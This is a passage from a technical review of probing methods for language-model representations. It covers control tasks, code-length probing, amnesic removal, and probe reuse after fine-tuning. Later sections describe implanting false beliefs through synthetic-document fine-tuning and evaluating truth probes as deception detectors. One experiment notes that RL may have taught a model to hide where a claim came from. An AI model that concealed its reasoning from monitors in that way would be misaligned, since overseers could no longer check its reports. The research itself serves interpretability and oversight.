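| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
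| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes do almost equally well on the real tags. But the 1,000-unit probe can memorise random tags for most of the text, so much of its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags might come from memorisation. Dropout, the most common way to constrain a probe, slightly lowered this probe's selectivity. Using fewer hidden units or fewer training sentences worked better.

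Selectivity also reverses the ranking of ELMo's two layers. A linear probe tags parts of speech more accurately from layer 1 than from layer 2 (97.2% against 96.6%), but it is more selective on layer 2 (31.4 against 26.0). The reversal comes entirely from the control task, where accuracy falls from 71.2% on layer 1 to 65.2% on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1 and that the probe there relies on it more. This is a reason to doubt that layer 1 represents parts of speech better, but it doesn't show that layer 2 does.

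Control accuracy therefore depends on the layer as well as on the probe, so it is hard to use as a measure of the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) illustrates the problem with a method that prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although another test had ranked it as the most selective. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control task is too unlike language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best solution is simply to memorise each word's tag.

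Belinkov adds that it is less clear how to build control tasks for properties of whole sentences. One approach is to identify a shortcut a probe could take, then randomise the labels so that only the shortcut helps predict them. For the statement-judging model, a researcher could give each city a random label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the idea to token position. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the answer. Hidden states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. As a control, the study shuffled the real labels among hidden states at the same position and retrained the probes. All 50 real probes beat these controls, so they must detect something besides position. The average gap was 0.28 for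 Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

A more radical option is to leave the readout untrained. In *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026) projected image models' representations onto 256 fixed random directions and tested how well the resulting values predicted which inputs would be difficult for the finished model. Such a readout can't adapt to the property being probed, except in a final calibration step, but it also detects very little. In a model that estimates which way surfaces face, the share of variation in difficulty it explained rose from 2.8% to 6.4% over training.

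Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, train the model itself, but with random rewards that don't depend on whether an answer is correct. They gave two OLMo 2 checkpoints identical sample answers to arithmetic problems and identical random rewards. The checkpoint from the end of pre-training gained 2.9 percentage points on average, and the one from shortly after midtraining began gained 13.7. The rewards can't explain this difference, so it must come from the checkpoints. However, the method measures the performance a whole model can reach with more training and doesn't show which layers are responsible.

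### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. In their online code, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without compression. Sender and receiver both train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next block, which is larger. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With $K$ possible labels and blocks that end at $t_1<\dots<t_S=n$, the total length is

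$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2p_{\theta_i}(z_j\mid h_j)$$

Here $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, sending that label takes about 0.014 bits. At a probability of 0.5, it takes a full bit. A probe that needs a lot of data to become accurate uses more bits for the earlier blocks, which it predicts badly, so two probes with the same final accuracy can have very different code lengths.

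Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers. On ELMo's word embeddings, below both recurrent layers, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). As expected, the code was shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302 kilobits). Encoding either set of tags without the hidden states would take about 5,100 kilobits. A second coding method, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and prunes unneeded units, gave similar lengths. After pruning, probes for the real tags had 33 to 75 units in each hidden layer, and probes for the random tags had 137 to 481.

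Code length was also more stable than accuracy. When Voita and Titov changed only the probe's random seed, the more accurate of ELMo's two upper layers was sometimes layer 1 and sometimes layer 2. Layer 1 consistently had the shorter code, at 96 kilobits against 115 for layer 2 in the main run.

For the same model and task, layer 1 does better on code length and layer 2 does better on selectivity. Code length measures how easily a probe can learn the tags by any route, including by recognising words, while selectivity penalises a layer for making words easy to recognise. Which layer counts as "the part-of-speech layer" therefore depends on which measure the researcher cares about. Code length also depends on the type of probe and the dataset, so it isn't a property of the layer alone.

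### Could the words alone give the answer?

A probe can also succeed only because the input makes the property easy to predict, which shows nothing about what the network learned. If most of the false statements in the city dataset, but few of the true ones, mentioned France, a probe could separate true from false at any layer where it could detect the word "France". A classifier given only word counts would also succeed, which would reveal the problem.

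Three other baselines are useful: guessing the most common label every time, probing the input embeddings, and probing a network with random weights. Voita and Titov compared the last two with ELMo's first trained layer. Their untrained network kept the trained word embeddings and had random weights above them. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Property | Embeddings | Untrained layer 1 | Trained layer 1 |
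|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| Type of phrase | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
| Type of named entity | 92.3 | 93.5 | 95.0 |
| Semantic role (who did what to whom) | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 |
| Semantic relation between two nouns | 55.8 | 69.1 | 75.2 |

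A probe on the untrained layer scores higher than one on the embeddings every time, because random weights still mix each word with its neighbours and the probe can learn to use that context. On parts of speech, a probe reaches 97.8% accuracy with the trained ELMo and 95.7% without any training of the recurrent layers, so the high score is weak evidence about what ELMo learned. The type of phrase gives much better evidence despite a lower score, since random layers add 1.7 points to the embeddings' score and trained layers add 10.5.

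### Does the network use what the probe finds?

Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which a property had the same value in all of a model's training examples, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still predict the property from the trained model's hidden states. One way to test whether a model uses a property is to remove it and see whether the model's behavior changes.

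Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe with weight matrix $W$ and deleted the part of every hidden state that it reads:

$$h\leftarrow(I-W^{+}W)\,h$$

Here $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$. Another probe might still find the property in other directions, so they repeated the step until new probes did no better than guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered hidden states to BERT's output layer and counted how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

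The values in the table are percentages, except for the number of directions removed. BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, and it predicted words with about 94% accuracy before any directions were removed.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
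| Part of speech, 45 types | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Probes detect phrase boundaries far better than chance, yet removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. This is the study's clearest case of information that can be decoded but that the output layer does not use, although earlier layers may have used it. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how accurately a probe detects a property and the effect of removing that property, but with only six properties, they could have detected only a very strong correlation.

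Removal can damage other things too. Removing grammatical relations took out 738 of the hidden states' 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions was nearly as harmful. In a second experiment, the researchers hid the words BERT had to predict, as in its pre-training. Accuracy after removing grammatical relations was 4.67%, the same as in the random control. By the study's own rule, this result is not evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. The random control may also be too lenient, since the directions a probe finds could carry more of the hidden states' variance than random ones.

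The result for the 12 parts of speech is more convincing because the errors are the kind that losing part-of-speech information would cause. With the words hidden, removing this information cut accuracy from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In one sentence, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". When Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct part of speech as an extra input and retrained the output layer, its accuracy recovered fully. Retraining alone improves accuracy by a few points, so the recovery is good but not perfect evidence that they had removed little else.

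A small effect on behaviour can also mislead, because the removal may not have lasted. The method removes only what a linear probe can detect, and later layers can rebuild the property from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers recovered to within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy.

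Other interventions have given probes more support by showing that a probe can find information the model uses. Giulianelli and colleagues, whose work Belinkov reviews, adjusted a language model's hidden states along a probe's gradient, which improved the model's performance on sentences that test subject-verb agreement.

### Why a rising profile doesn't mean more information

When probe accuracy rises from layer to layer, it is tempting to conclude that the network is adding information about the property. It can't be. Let $S_\ell$ be the hidden states at all token positions after layer $\ell$, and let $H(Z\mid S_\ell)$ be the uncertainty about a property $Z$ that remains for someone who knows them. Each layer computes $S_{\ell+1}$ from $S_\ell$ by a fixed rule, so anyone who knows $S_\ell$ can work out $S_{\ell+1}$ and learns nothing from being told it:

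$$H(Z\mid S_\ell)=H(Z\mid S_\ell,S_{\ell+1})\le H(Z\mid S_{\ell+1})$$

The input text always holds at least as much information about a property as any layer does, if information is measured as the reduction in uncertainty about that property. Pimentel and colleagues used this result, called the data-processing inequality, to question what it means for a layer to "encode" a property.

Layers can make information easier to read. For example, suppose each statement places a French or American city in either France or the United States. Let $a$ be $1$ if the city is French and $-1$ if it is American, and let $b$ be $1$ if the statement names France and $-1$ if it names the United States. The statement is true when $a=b$. A hidden state of $(a,b)$ determines whether the statement is true, but a linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. A linear probe trained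 in the usual way would give every statement a 50% probability of being true. If the next layer adds the product $ab$ as a third coordinate, a linear probe can classify all four combinations correctly.

Mao and colleagues express this difference with predictive $\mathcal V$-information, which measures how much information a chosen family of predictors can extract. In the example, both layers contain one bit of ordinary information about truth, but the amount linear probes can extract rises from zero bits to one. Ordinary information ignores how hard the extraction is, so by that measure a mathematical question contains its answer.

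The inequality applies to all positions taken together, so a single hidden state can still gain information that attention brings in from other positions. In the statement-judging model, a profile at the final colon may rise because information about the city and country reaches that position, because the model has compared them, or both. Probing the city's and country's positions separately would help distinguish these explanations. A profile may fall because the information is gone from that position, or only because it has become harder for that type of probe to read.

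### What a peak layer means

The best-known depth profile comes from Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They trained probes that could draw on all layers from the embeddings up to layer $\ell$, and recorded how much the score improved when they added each layer. With $\Delta_\ell$ for the improvement from layer $\ell$, they summarised each property by an expected layer:

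$$\bar\ell=\frac{\sum_{\ell\ge1}\ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell\ge1}\Delta_\ell}$$

They also trained a probe on a weighted mixture of all the layers and looked at which layers got the most weight. By both measures, the properties followed the order of the steps in a traditional language-processing program: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical relations, semantic roles, and then which expressions refer to the same thing.

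The two measures gave different results for where in the network this happens. In the 24-layer BERT, the score for many properties improved most in layers 1 to 7, but the mixture gave most weight to layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples that a probe can guess from shallow cues. In one dataset, their probe got 89% of part-of-speech tags right from the input to the first layer. The expected layer excludes examples that the probe already gets right at that point, but it still depends on the mix of easy and hard examples among the rest. Suppose that for two properties, the probe gets easy examples right at layer 2 and hard ones at layer 12. If 90% of the examples are easy for one property and 50% for the other, the expected layers are 3 and 7, although the network treats both properties the same way.

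Individual sentences don't always follow the order either. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. They relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team, only after labelling it as the thing being "smoked".

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the result and concluded that the separation into stages "lacks conclusive empirical support". Using a probe that also accounts for token position, training round and random seed, they found stronger regularities than those across layers. They therefore doubt that layer depth is the best way to explain how BERT works.

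The layer where removing a property does the most harm can differ from the layer where a probe decodes it best. In the 12-layer BERT with the words visible, probes could read parts of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing this information did the most harm at layer 11, where it lowered word accuracy by 41 points. With the words hidden, removal did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, while probes were most accurate towards the final layers.

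Which layer gives the best probe also depends on the data. In many models, middle layers support better probes than the last ones. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) found that in an 86-million-parameter image transformer trained to label photographs, the deeper layers did worse mainly because the probing images differed from the pre-training images. A mid-network peak may therefore show that the last layers specialise in data similar to the pre-training data, rather than that the middle layers are better in general. Researchers had at first attributed the peak to pre-training on next-token prediction.

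A layer also has several places to attach a probe. The same study recorded eight, including the layer's output, which researchers usually probe, and the activation inside the feed-forward block. The feed-forward activation worked best when the images differed strongly from the pre-training data, and the normalised output of the attention block worked best when they differed little. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compared 270 combinations of image model and dataset. The feed-forward activation was part of the best choice in 64.8% of them, and the usual output in only 5.9%. Choosing the best layer and place in hindsight improved accuracy by up to 10 points, but a researcher who had to choose in advance would gain less. In a standard image transformer, the feed-forward activation is four times as long as the layer's output, so its probe has four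 times as many weights. Comparing the two at equal length would show how much of the advantage comes from size.

Small differences between layers may be noise. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DirectProbe*, found that the accuracy of one type of probe varied by as much as 8% between training runs on a task about the meanings of prepositions. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, offer a formula for how much data a comparison needs. By this formula, guaranteeing accuracy within 5 points on vectors of 4,096 numbers takes about 73 million training examples. Their worked example gives 40,000 because it counts the possible probes as $2^{32}\times4{,}097$, but 4,097 weights with $2^{32}$ values each allow $(2^{32})^{4097}$. They also offer a more practical method, which is to draw repeated samples from the test data and check how often the difference between two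 probes is statistically significant, with 80% as the usual target.

### A checklist for probing results

Belinkov doesn't expect every study to run every control, and which ones matter depends on the claim. For a claim about a layer, these are the most useful:

- Name the token position, the exact place in the layer and the length of the vectors there.
- Keep words, names and sentence templates from appearing in both the training and test sets if the probe could memorise them.
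- Put the score next to those from the most common label, word counts, input embeddings and an untrained network. If the claim is about further training, include the base model.
- Train the same probe on control labels that preserve the likeliest shortcut, such as word identity or position.
- To compare how easily a probe can read two layers, report code lengths or accuracy at several training-set sizes.
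- Repeat the probe with several seeds, and treat layers as tied if their scores overlap.
- Choose the peak layer on one set of inputs and report its score on another.
- Before claiming that the network uses the property, remove or alter it and measure the behaviour, with an equally large random change as the control.
- After a low score, try a non-linear probe and other token positions before concluding that the information is absent.

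## What do probes find before and after further training?

Information from pre-training is usually still decodable after further training, though often from fewer layers or in a form that a probe trained on the base model decodes poorly. Researchers can train a new probe on each checkpoint to test whether the information is still decodable, or apply the base model's probe unchanged to the later checkpoint to test whether the information is still encoded in the same way. Many studies use only one of these methods.

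### Refitted and reused probes

A refitted probe tests whether the information is still decodable. A reused probe tests whether it is still decodable in the same way. Suppose layer 20 of the statement-judging model carries truth as a signal of $+1$ or $-1$ along one direction, with random noise of standard deviation 0.5 in every direction. A probe that reads this direction is right 97.7% of the time. If further training rotates the signal by an angle $\theta$, the old probe picks up only part of it:

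$$\text{accuracy of the old probe}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{0.5}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normally distributed number is below the point $z$ standard deviations above its average. The old probe's accuracy drops to 84.1% at 60 degrees and to 50% at 90 degrees. A refitted probe still scores 97.7% at any angle.

The old probe can also fail without rotation. If further training adds a constant 1 along the probe's direction, true statements average 2 and false ones average 0. The old probe, whose threshold is 0, then misclassifies half of the false statements, and its accuracy falls to 75%. Moving the threshold to 1 restores the original 97.7%. Refitting only the threshold is therefore useful before concluding that the direction changed.

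| Old probe on new checkpoint | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The information is still there in much the same form |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The information moved to other directions, or its scale or average shifted |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | A linear probe can no longer read it at that layer and position |
| Accurate | Inaccurate | The refitted probe had too little data or trained badly, since the old direction still works |

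The table applies only if the probe worked on the base model. If it didn't, but a refitted probe works after further training, the training made the information easier to read or brought it to that token position. Either can happen without the model learning anything new about the property. Both checkpoints also need the probe controls described earlier, because further training can make a shortcut easier to read too.

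### Does grammar survive fine-tuning?

Early work used refitted probes on BERT and related models. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on several tasks, including CoLA (is this sentence grammatical?) and SST-2 (is this film review positive?). They then trained linear probes on every layer. One probing task was to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped.

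The probe's input was either the hidden state of the marker token at the start of the sentence or the average hidden state over all tokens. The table shows how much fine-tuning changed the probe's accuracy on the swapped-word task, in percentage points, averaged over layers 7 to 12.

| Model | CoLA, marker token | CoLA, all tokens | SST-2, marker token | SST-2, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.7 | +1.5 | −4.6 | −3.2 |
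| RoBERTa | +5.4 | +1.7 | −7.2 | −4.9 |
| ALBERT | +3.4 | +0.7 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

Changes in the lower layers were mostly smaller. Much of the information behind the gains from CoLA was already in the network, outside the marker tokens, so the gains are weak evidence of new grammatical knowledge, even though both tasks depend on noticing a broken sentence. Most of the gain disappeared when the probe used all tokens, and the fine-tuned models' marker tokens rarely did better than the average over all tokens in the original models.

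Mosbach and colleagues also found a likely mechanism for this effect. After they fine-tuned RoBERTa on CoLA, the marker token's attention in the last three layers spread over more of the sentence. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa with a classifier that used the average over all tokens, so the marker token had no special role, its attention changed much less.

The losses after SST-2 are harder to interpret. They appear with both kinds of probe input, so the information wasn't lost only from the marker token. Mosbach and colleagues say fine-tuning may have removed it or just made it unreadable to a linear probe.

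In one test, they reused the original word-predicting output layer, attaching it to the fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models and measuring perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity rose during fine-tuning, more for SST-2 than for CoLA. Replacing the last layers with their pre-trained versions showed that those layers caused most of the rise. The old output layer no longer suited the new hidden states, which could happen whether the information was lost or only changed form.

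In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) probed single words instead of whole sentences. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on six tasks and trained new linear probes for parts of speech, phrases and word meanings. In BERT, the scores generally held steady until layer 9. In RoBERTa and XLNet, they began to fall at about layer 5, and in the upper layers they fell by more than 35% in RoBERTa and more than 70% in XLNet.

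The networks still encoded parts of speech despite those drops. Durrani and colleagues also trained probes on only the most informative 5% of coordinates from all layers together. These probes tagged 94.7% to 95.8% of words correctly in the fine-tuned RoBERTa and XLNet models, compared with 96.7% for RoBERTa and 96.5% for XLNet before fine-tuning. With the least informative 5%, accuracy in XLNet fell from 91.2% to 10.3% after fine-tuning on one of the tasks. Fine-tuning left fewer copies of the information, and most of those were in the lower layers.

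The effect also depended on the task. Grammar stayed readable in the upper layers after fine-tuning on RTE, MRPC and STS-B, but became less readable after fine-tuning on SST-2, QNLI and MNLI. Durrani and colleagues suggest that the first three tasks rely more on grammar, but those three tasks also have the smallest training sets. RTE has about 2,500 examples and SST-2 has 67,000, so the model gets about 27 times as many updates on SST-2 for the same number of passes through the data. Fine-tuning on equal numbers of examples would separate the two explanations.

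Durrani and colleagues also removed layers to test whether grammatical information mattered. Without its top six layers, RoBERTa scored 84.4% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 86.4% for the full model. Without its bottom six, it scored 61.6%. They attribute the larger loss to missing grammatical information, but removing the bottom layers also gives the remaining layers unfamiliar inputs, which could account for much of the loss.

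### Recall and probe accuracy after SFT

More recent work probes for information that the model has to get from the prompt. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave models a list that pairs names with one-word tasks, then some distracting text, then a question about one of the names. The model is correct if it scores the right task above the other candidates. A linear probe is trained to predict the right task from the hidden state at the last token of the question. The pairs are new in every trial, so neither the model nor the probe can succeed by remembering them.

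One study compared four public checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. Between the base model and the SFT model, failures fell from 194 to 58 out of 400, while probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953. The later stages changed little, with 49 failures after DPO and 48 after RL.

If both scores cover the same trials, the model's own accuracy rose from 51.5% to 85.5%, about twice the probe's gain, and the gap between them shrank from 27 points to 10. This suggests that SFT made the right task easier to read at the end of the question and brought the model's answers closer to what the probe could already read. The correlation between the probe's and the model's rankings of the candidates also rose, from 0.37 to 0.67.

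The rise in probe accuracy is weak evidence that the model gained a new ability to represent the pairs. The base model may have represented them well at their original positions in the list but retrieved them less reliably when asked about them. Probing at those positions would help to test this. The comparison also covers only one model family, and its raw data and analysis code are not in the public release.

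The initial gap also doesn't show that the base model had the answer and discarded it. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample with two options. The model always scores option A at 0, and scores option B at $-1$ when B is correct and $-2$ when it isn't. It always picks A, but B's score shows which option is correct. A probe on the hidden state would be right whenever the model is wrong, even though the output scores contain the same information.

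They tested for such a loss in the fully pre-trained Pythia-1.4B. On the 193 questions the model got wrong, a decoder trained on the last hidden state found the right answer 14.0% of the time, and one trained on the output scores did so 18.1% of the time. These results show no sign of a loss, but the sample is too small to rule one out.

### When a probe shows no trend

Reinforcement learning gave a different pattern. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a version of Olmo-3-7B through 2,400 steps of RL on programming tasks. With ten pairs in the prompt, recall fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while refitted probes showed no detectable trend. One possible explanation is that the model kept the information but became worse at using it.

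But the test had little power to detect a loss. The run has five usable checkpoints. If the test used only those, Spearman's rank correlation could reach significance only if the scores fell at every step, because one pair of neighbouring scores in the wrong order gives a p-value of 0.083. Each measurement used 300 trials, so an accuracy near 0.8 would have a standard error of at least 2 points, or more if only some of the trials were used for testing. The test could easily miss a drop of a few points. The fall in recall is only about two standard errors if the trials at the two checkpoints were independent.

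Accuracy can also stay level while the information gets weaker. A probe may still pick the right answer but give it a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.99, which would increase the code length. To support the claim that the information stayed constant, a researcher would have to decide in advance how large a change would matter and show that the confidence interval excludes changes that large.

Another comparison in the same work did show a decline. The score of a probe trained on the base model and reused through RL on code fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of refitted probes fell from 0.864 to 0.792. Both declines were statistically significant. The p-values match a test on seven checkpoints, which may partly explain why this test showed a decline and the other did not. Ravulapalli and Chadha don't reconcile the two results, so the claim that RL left the information intact has little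 support.

The reused probe lost 15 points and the refitted ones about 7. These figures can't be used to divide the loss between rotation and lost information, because a shifted threshold also lowers the reused probe's score, and information that merely becomes harder for a linear probe to read lowers the refitted probes' scores. They do show that the old probe fitted the later checkpoints less well, so anyone who uses a probe to monitor a model should test it again after each round of training. Ravulapalli and Chadha cite a study by Duan in which fine-tuning made old probes unreliable, while storing the weights at lower precision did not.

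### Implanted facts

In all of these studies, researchers had to guess what further training might have added. Implanted facts offer a clearer test of new content because researchers choose the claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a method called synthetic document fine-tuning to train Llama 3.3 70B on false claims, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. For each claim, another language model wrote a detailed description of a world where the claim was true, then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles and textbook passages. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama with LoRA.

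The claims came in four kinds:

- events after the model's training data ends, which nothing in that data contradicts;
- false versions of earlier events;
- subtle technical errors, such as concrete that repairs itself by absorbing methane;
- egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

Slocum and colleagues first trained a standard truth probe on layer 35 of the altered model, using 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions unrelated to the implanted claim. They then applied it to pairs of answers about the claim, one matching the implanted version and one matching the original. They counted the probe as reversed if it classified the implanted answer as true and the original answer as false.

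The probe is trained on the altered model, so a rotation of the hidden states can't explain its classifications. It also can't have learned the implanted claim from its training labels, because those come from other topics. For most claims, apart from the egregious ones, the probe's classifications were usually reversed. By this measure, further training had changed which answer the network represented as true.

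A stricter test gave a different result. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and also included 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained probes on layer 15 to label all the false claims false, including the implanted ones, and tested each probe on a fact left out of its training. The implanted true facts served as a control, because without them a probe could succeed by recognising material from the synthetic documents.

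These probes still identified most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed all the claims about events after the training data ends and three of the five about earlier events. When the probe was trained without the implanted true facts, it identified more of the claims about earlier events, so the synthetic documents seem to leave a detectable trace.

Slocum and colleagues describe the implanted claims that the probes missed as linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge, but their test does not establish that. Each probe's training data included only 19 other implanted falsehoods, so a failure shows only that the direction it learned did not generalize to the held-out claim. Another direction might still have separated that claim from genuine knowledge.

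The successes with claims about recent events are also the least surprising. The original model had learned nothing about those events that needed overwriting, and it often treated the false version as plausible before the further training. The three claims about earlier events are better evidence that training can replace what a model has already learned.

### Do truth probes measure belief?

Even the stricter probe may have been detecting something other than disbelief. Slocum and colleagues broke the probe's direction down into features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few more interpretable directions. Some features responded to false statements, as expected, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to whether something was normal or unusual. The synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, so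 the probe may have separated the implanted claims partly by how surprising they seemed.

The standard probe has the opposite problem, since it gave similar results for two methods with very different effects on behaviour. Its classifications also reversed when Slocum and colleagues put the false claim in a persuasive system prompt, without further training. The prompted models often dropped the claim when told to answer from common sense or when another model argued against it, while the models trained on documents mostly kept to it.

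The probe may track what counts as true in the current text, or the prompt may have changed what the model believed, but only while nothing challenged it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a case that fits the second explanation. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. In contrast, models playing characters in obviously fictional scenarios almost always returned to their real identity when told to stop.

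Smith and colleagues define a belief by how well it predicts what a system does in many situations, rather than by anything a probe finds. On that view, researchers have to check whether document training implanted a belief, as they would for any other belief. This can be difficult. After training on the false law of gravity, one of Slocum and colleagues' models used an inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A probe result at one token position in one kind of prompt isn't enough to decide whether the model believes the law.

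The way a false claim is presented in training also affects whether the model asserts it by default. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened the model's belief in only the egregious claims. But when they presented the same claims in conversations with a system prompt telling the model to pretend they were true, the model stopped asserting them once the prompt was removed.

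### False facts in the prompt

In a follow-up study, *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make a model treat any claim in its prompt as prior knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many claims, putting the relevant claim in a special tag before each document. They then put new false claims in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without citing the prompt. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9% for the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 claims.

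They didn't train a truth probe. Instead they used a Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that estimates how a middle-layer hidden state would affect the final output. At each layer, they counted how many of the ten top-scoring tokens were words such as "false" or "mistaken". These are the average counts just after the model had read the tag:

| Model | Claim in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
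|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on documents about one false claim | That claim | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false claim | A different false claim | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept claims in the tag | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to accept claims in the tag | False | 0.013 |

At first, the lens was fitted only on the original model and reused on the trained ones, so the low counts might have meant that it no longer suited them. Sutradhar and Roger checked this by fitting a new lens on each checkpoint. The results hardly changed, so a simple rotation of the hidden states is an unlikely explanation for the low counts.

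Their other controls make it less clear that the model believes the claims. When they put ordinary false statements in the system prompt without the tag, the count was 1.74 for the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained ones, so training lowered the count even for untagged claims. Training may have made the model more likely to accept statements in its system prompt, or it may have made the hidden states less likely to point towards words like "false", regardless of what the model took to be true. When asked directly, the model still distinguished real things from invented ones fairly well.

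Behaviour under pressure gives only partial support. After two rebuttals from the user, the trained model still asserted the false claim in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained on documents about a single claim kept asserting it more often. The lens counts didn't predict which claims the trained model would defend, but they were so close to zero that they varied little. Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, acted on the claims about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of the time without citing the prompt. This looks more like following instructions than belief.

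Adding RL raised the share of claims that Qwen3-8B still defended after two rebuttals to 55%. But the reward penalised any mention of the tag, including in the model's reasoning, so RL may have taught the model partly to hide where the claim came from. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this makes their behavioural measure harder to trust. Applying Slocum and colleagues' stricter probe to the same model would be useful, because the probe could detect a difference between true and false claims that doesn't show up as a word like "false".

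## Does further training change what a model represents or how it uses it?

Further training often changes how a model uses information it already represents, and sometimes it changes the representation too. Probing alone can't distinguish these two effects. The best evidence comes from studies that also examine the model's answers and swap layers or hidden states between checkpoints.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

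The best-known answer is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). According to this hypothesis, a language model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pre-training. Alignment, their term for the training that turns it into an assistant, teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts and answers, without RL. In a human study, its answers were as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* reports strong results with no further training, using only examples in the base model's prompt.

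*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that these tests mostly measured chat style, which cosmetic changes can improve a lot, rather than reasoning or new knowledge. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the superficial part of alignment and adds only that to a base model. This accounted for much of the improvement, especially in safety and in avoiding toxic text, but not all of it.

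Laubrock predicts from the hypothesis that further training should leave the model's representation of a text largely intact and change how the model turns that representation into an answer. A probe trained on the base model's hidden states for the text should then still work after further training, and swapping those hidden states between checkpoints should not affect the answer. The hypothesis doesn't mention layers and doesn't require the changes to be near the output.

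### Human or AI?

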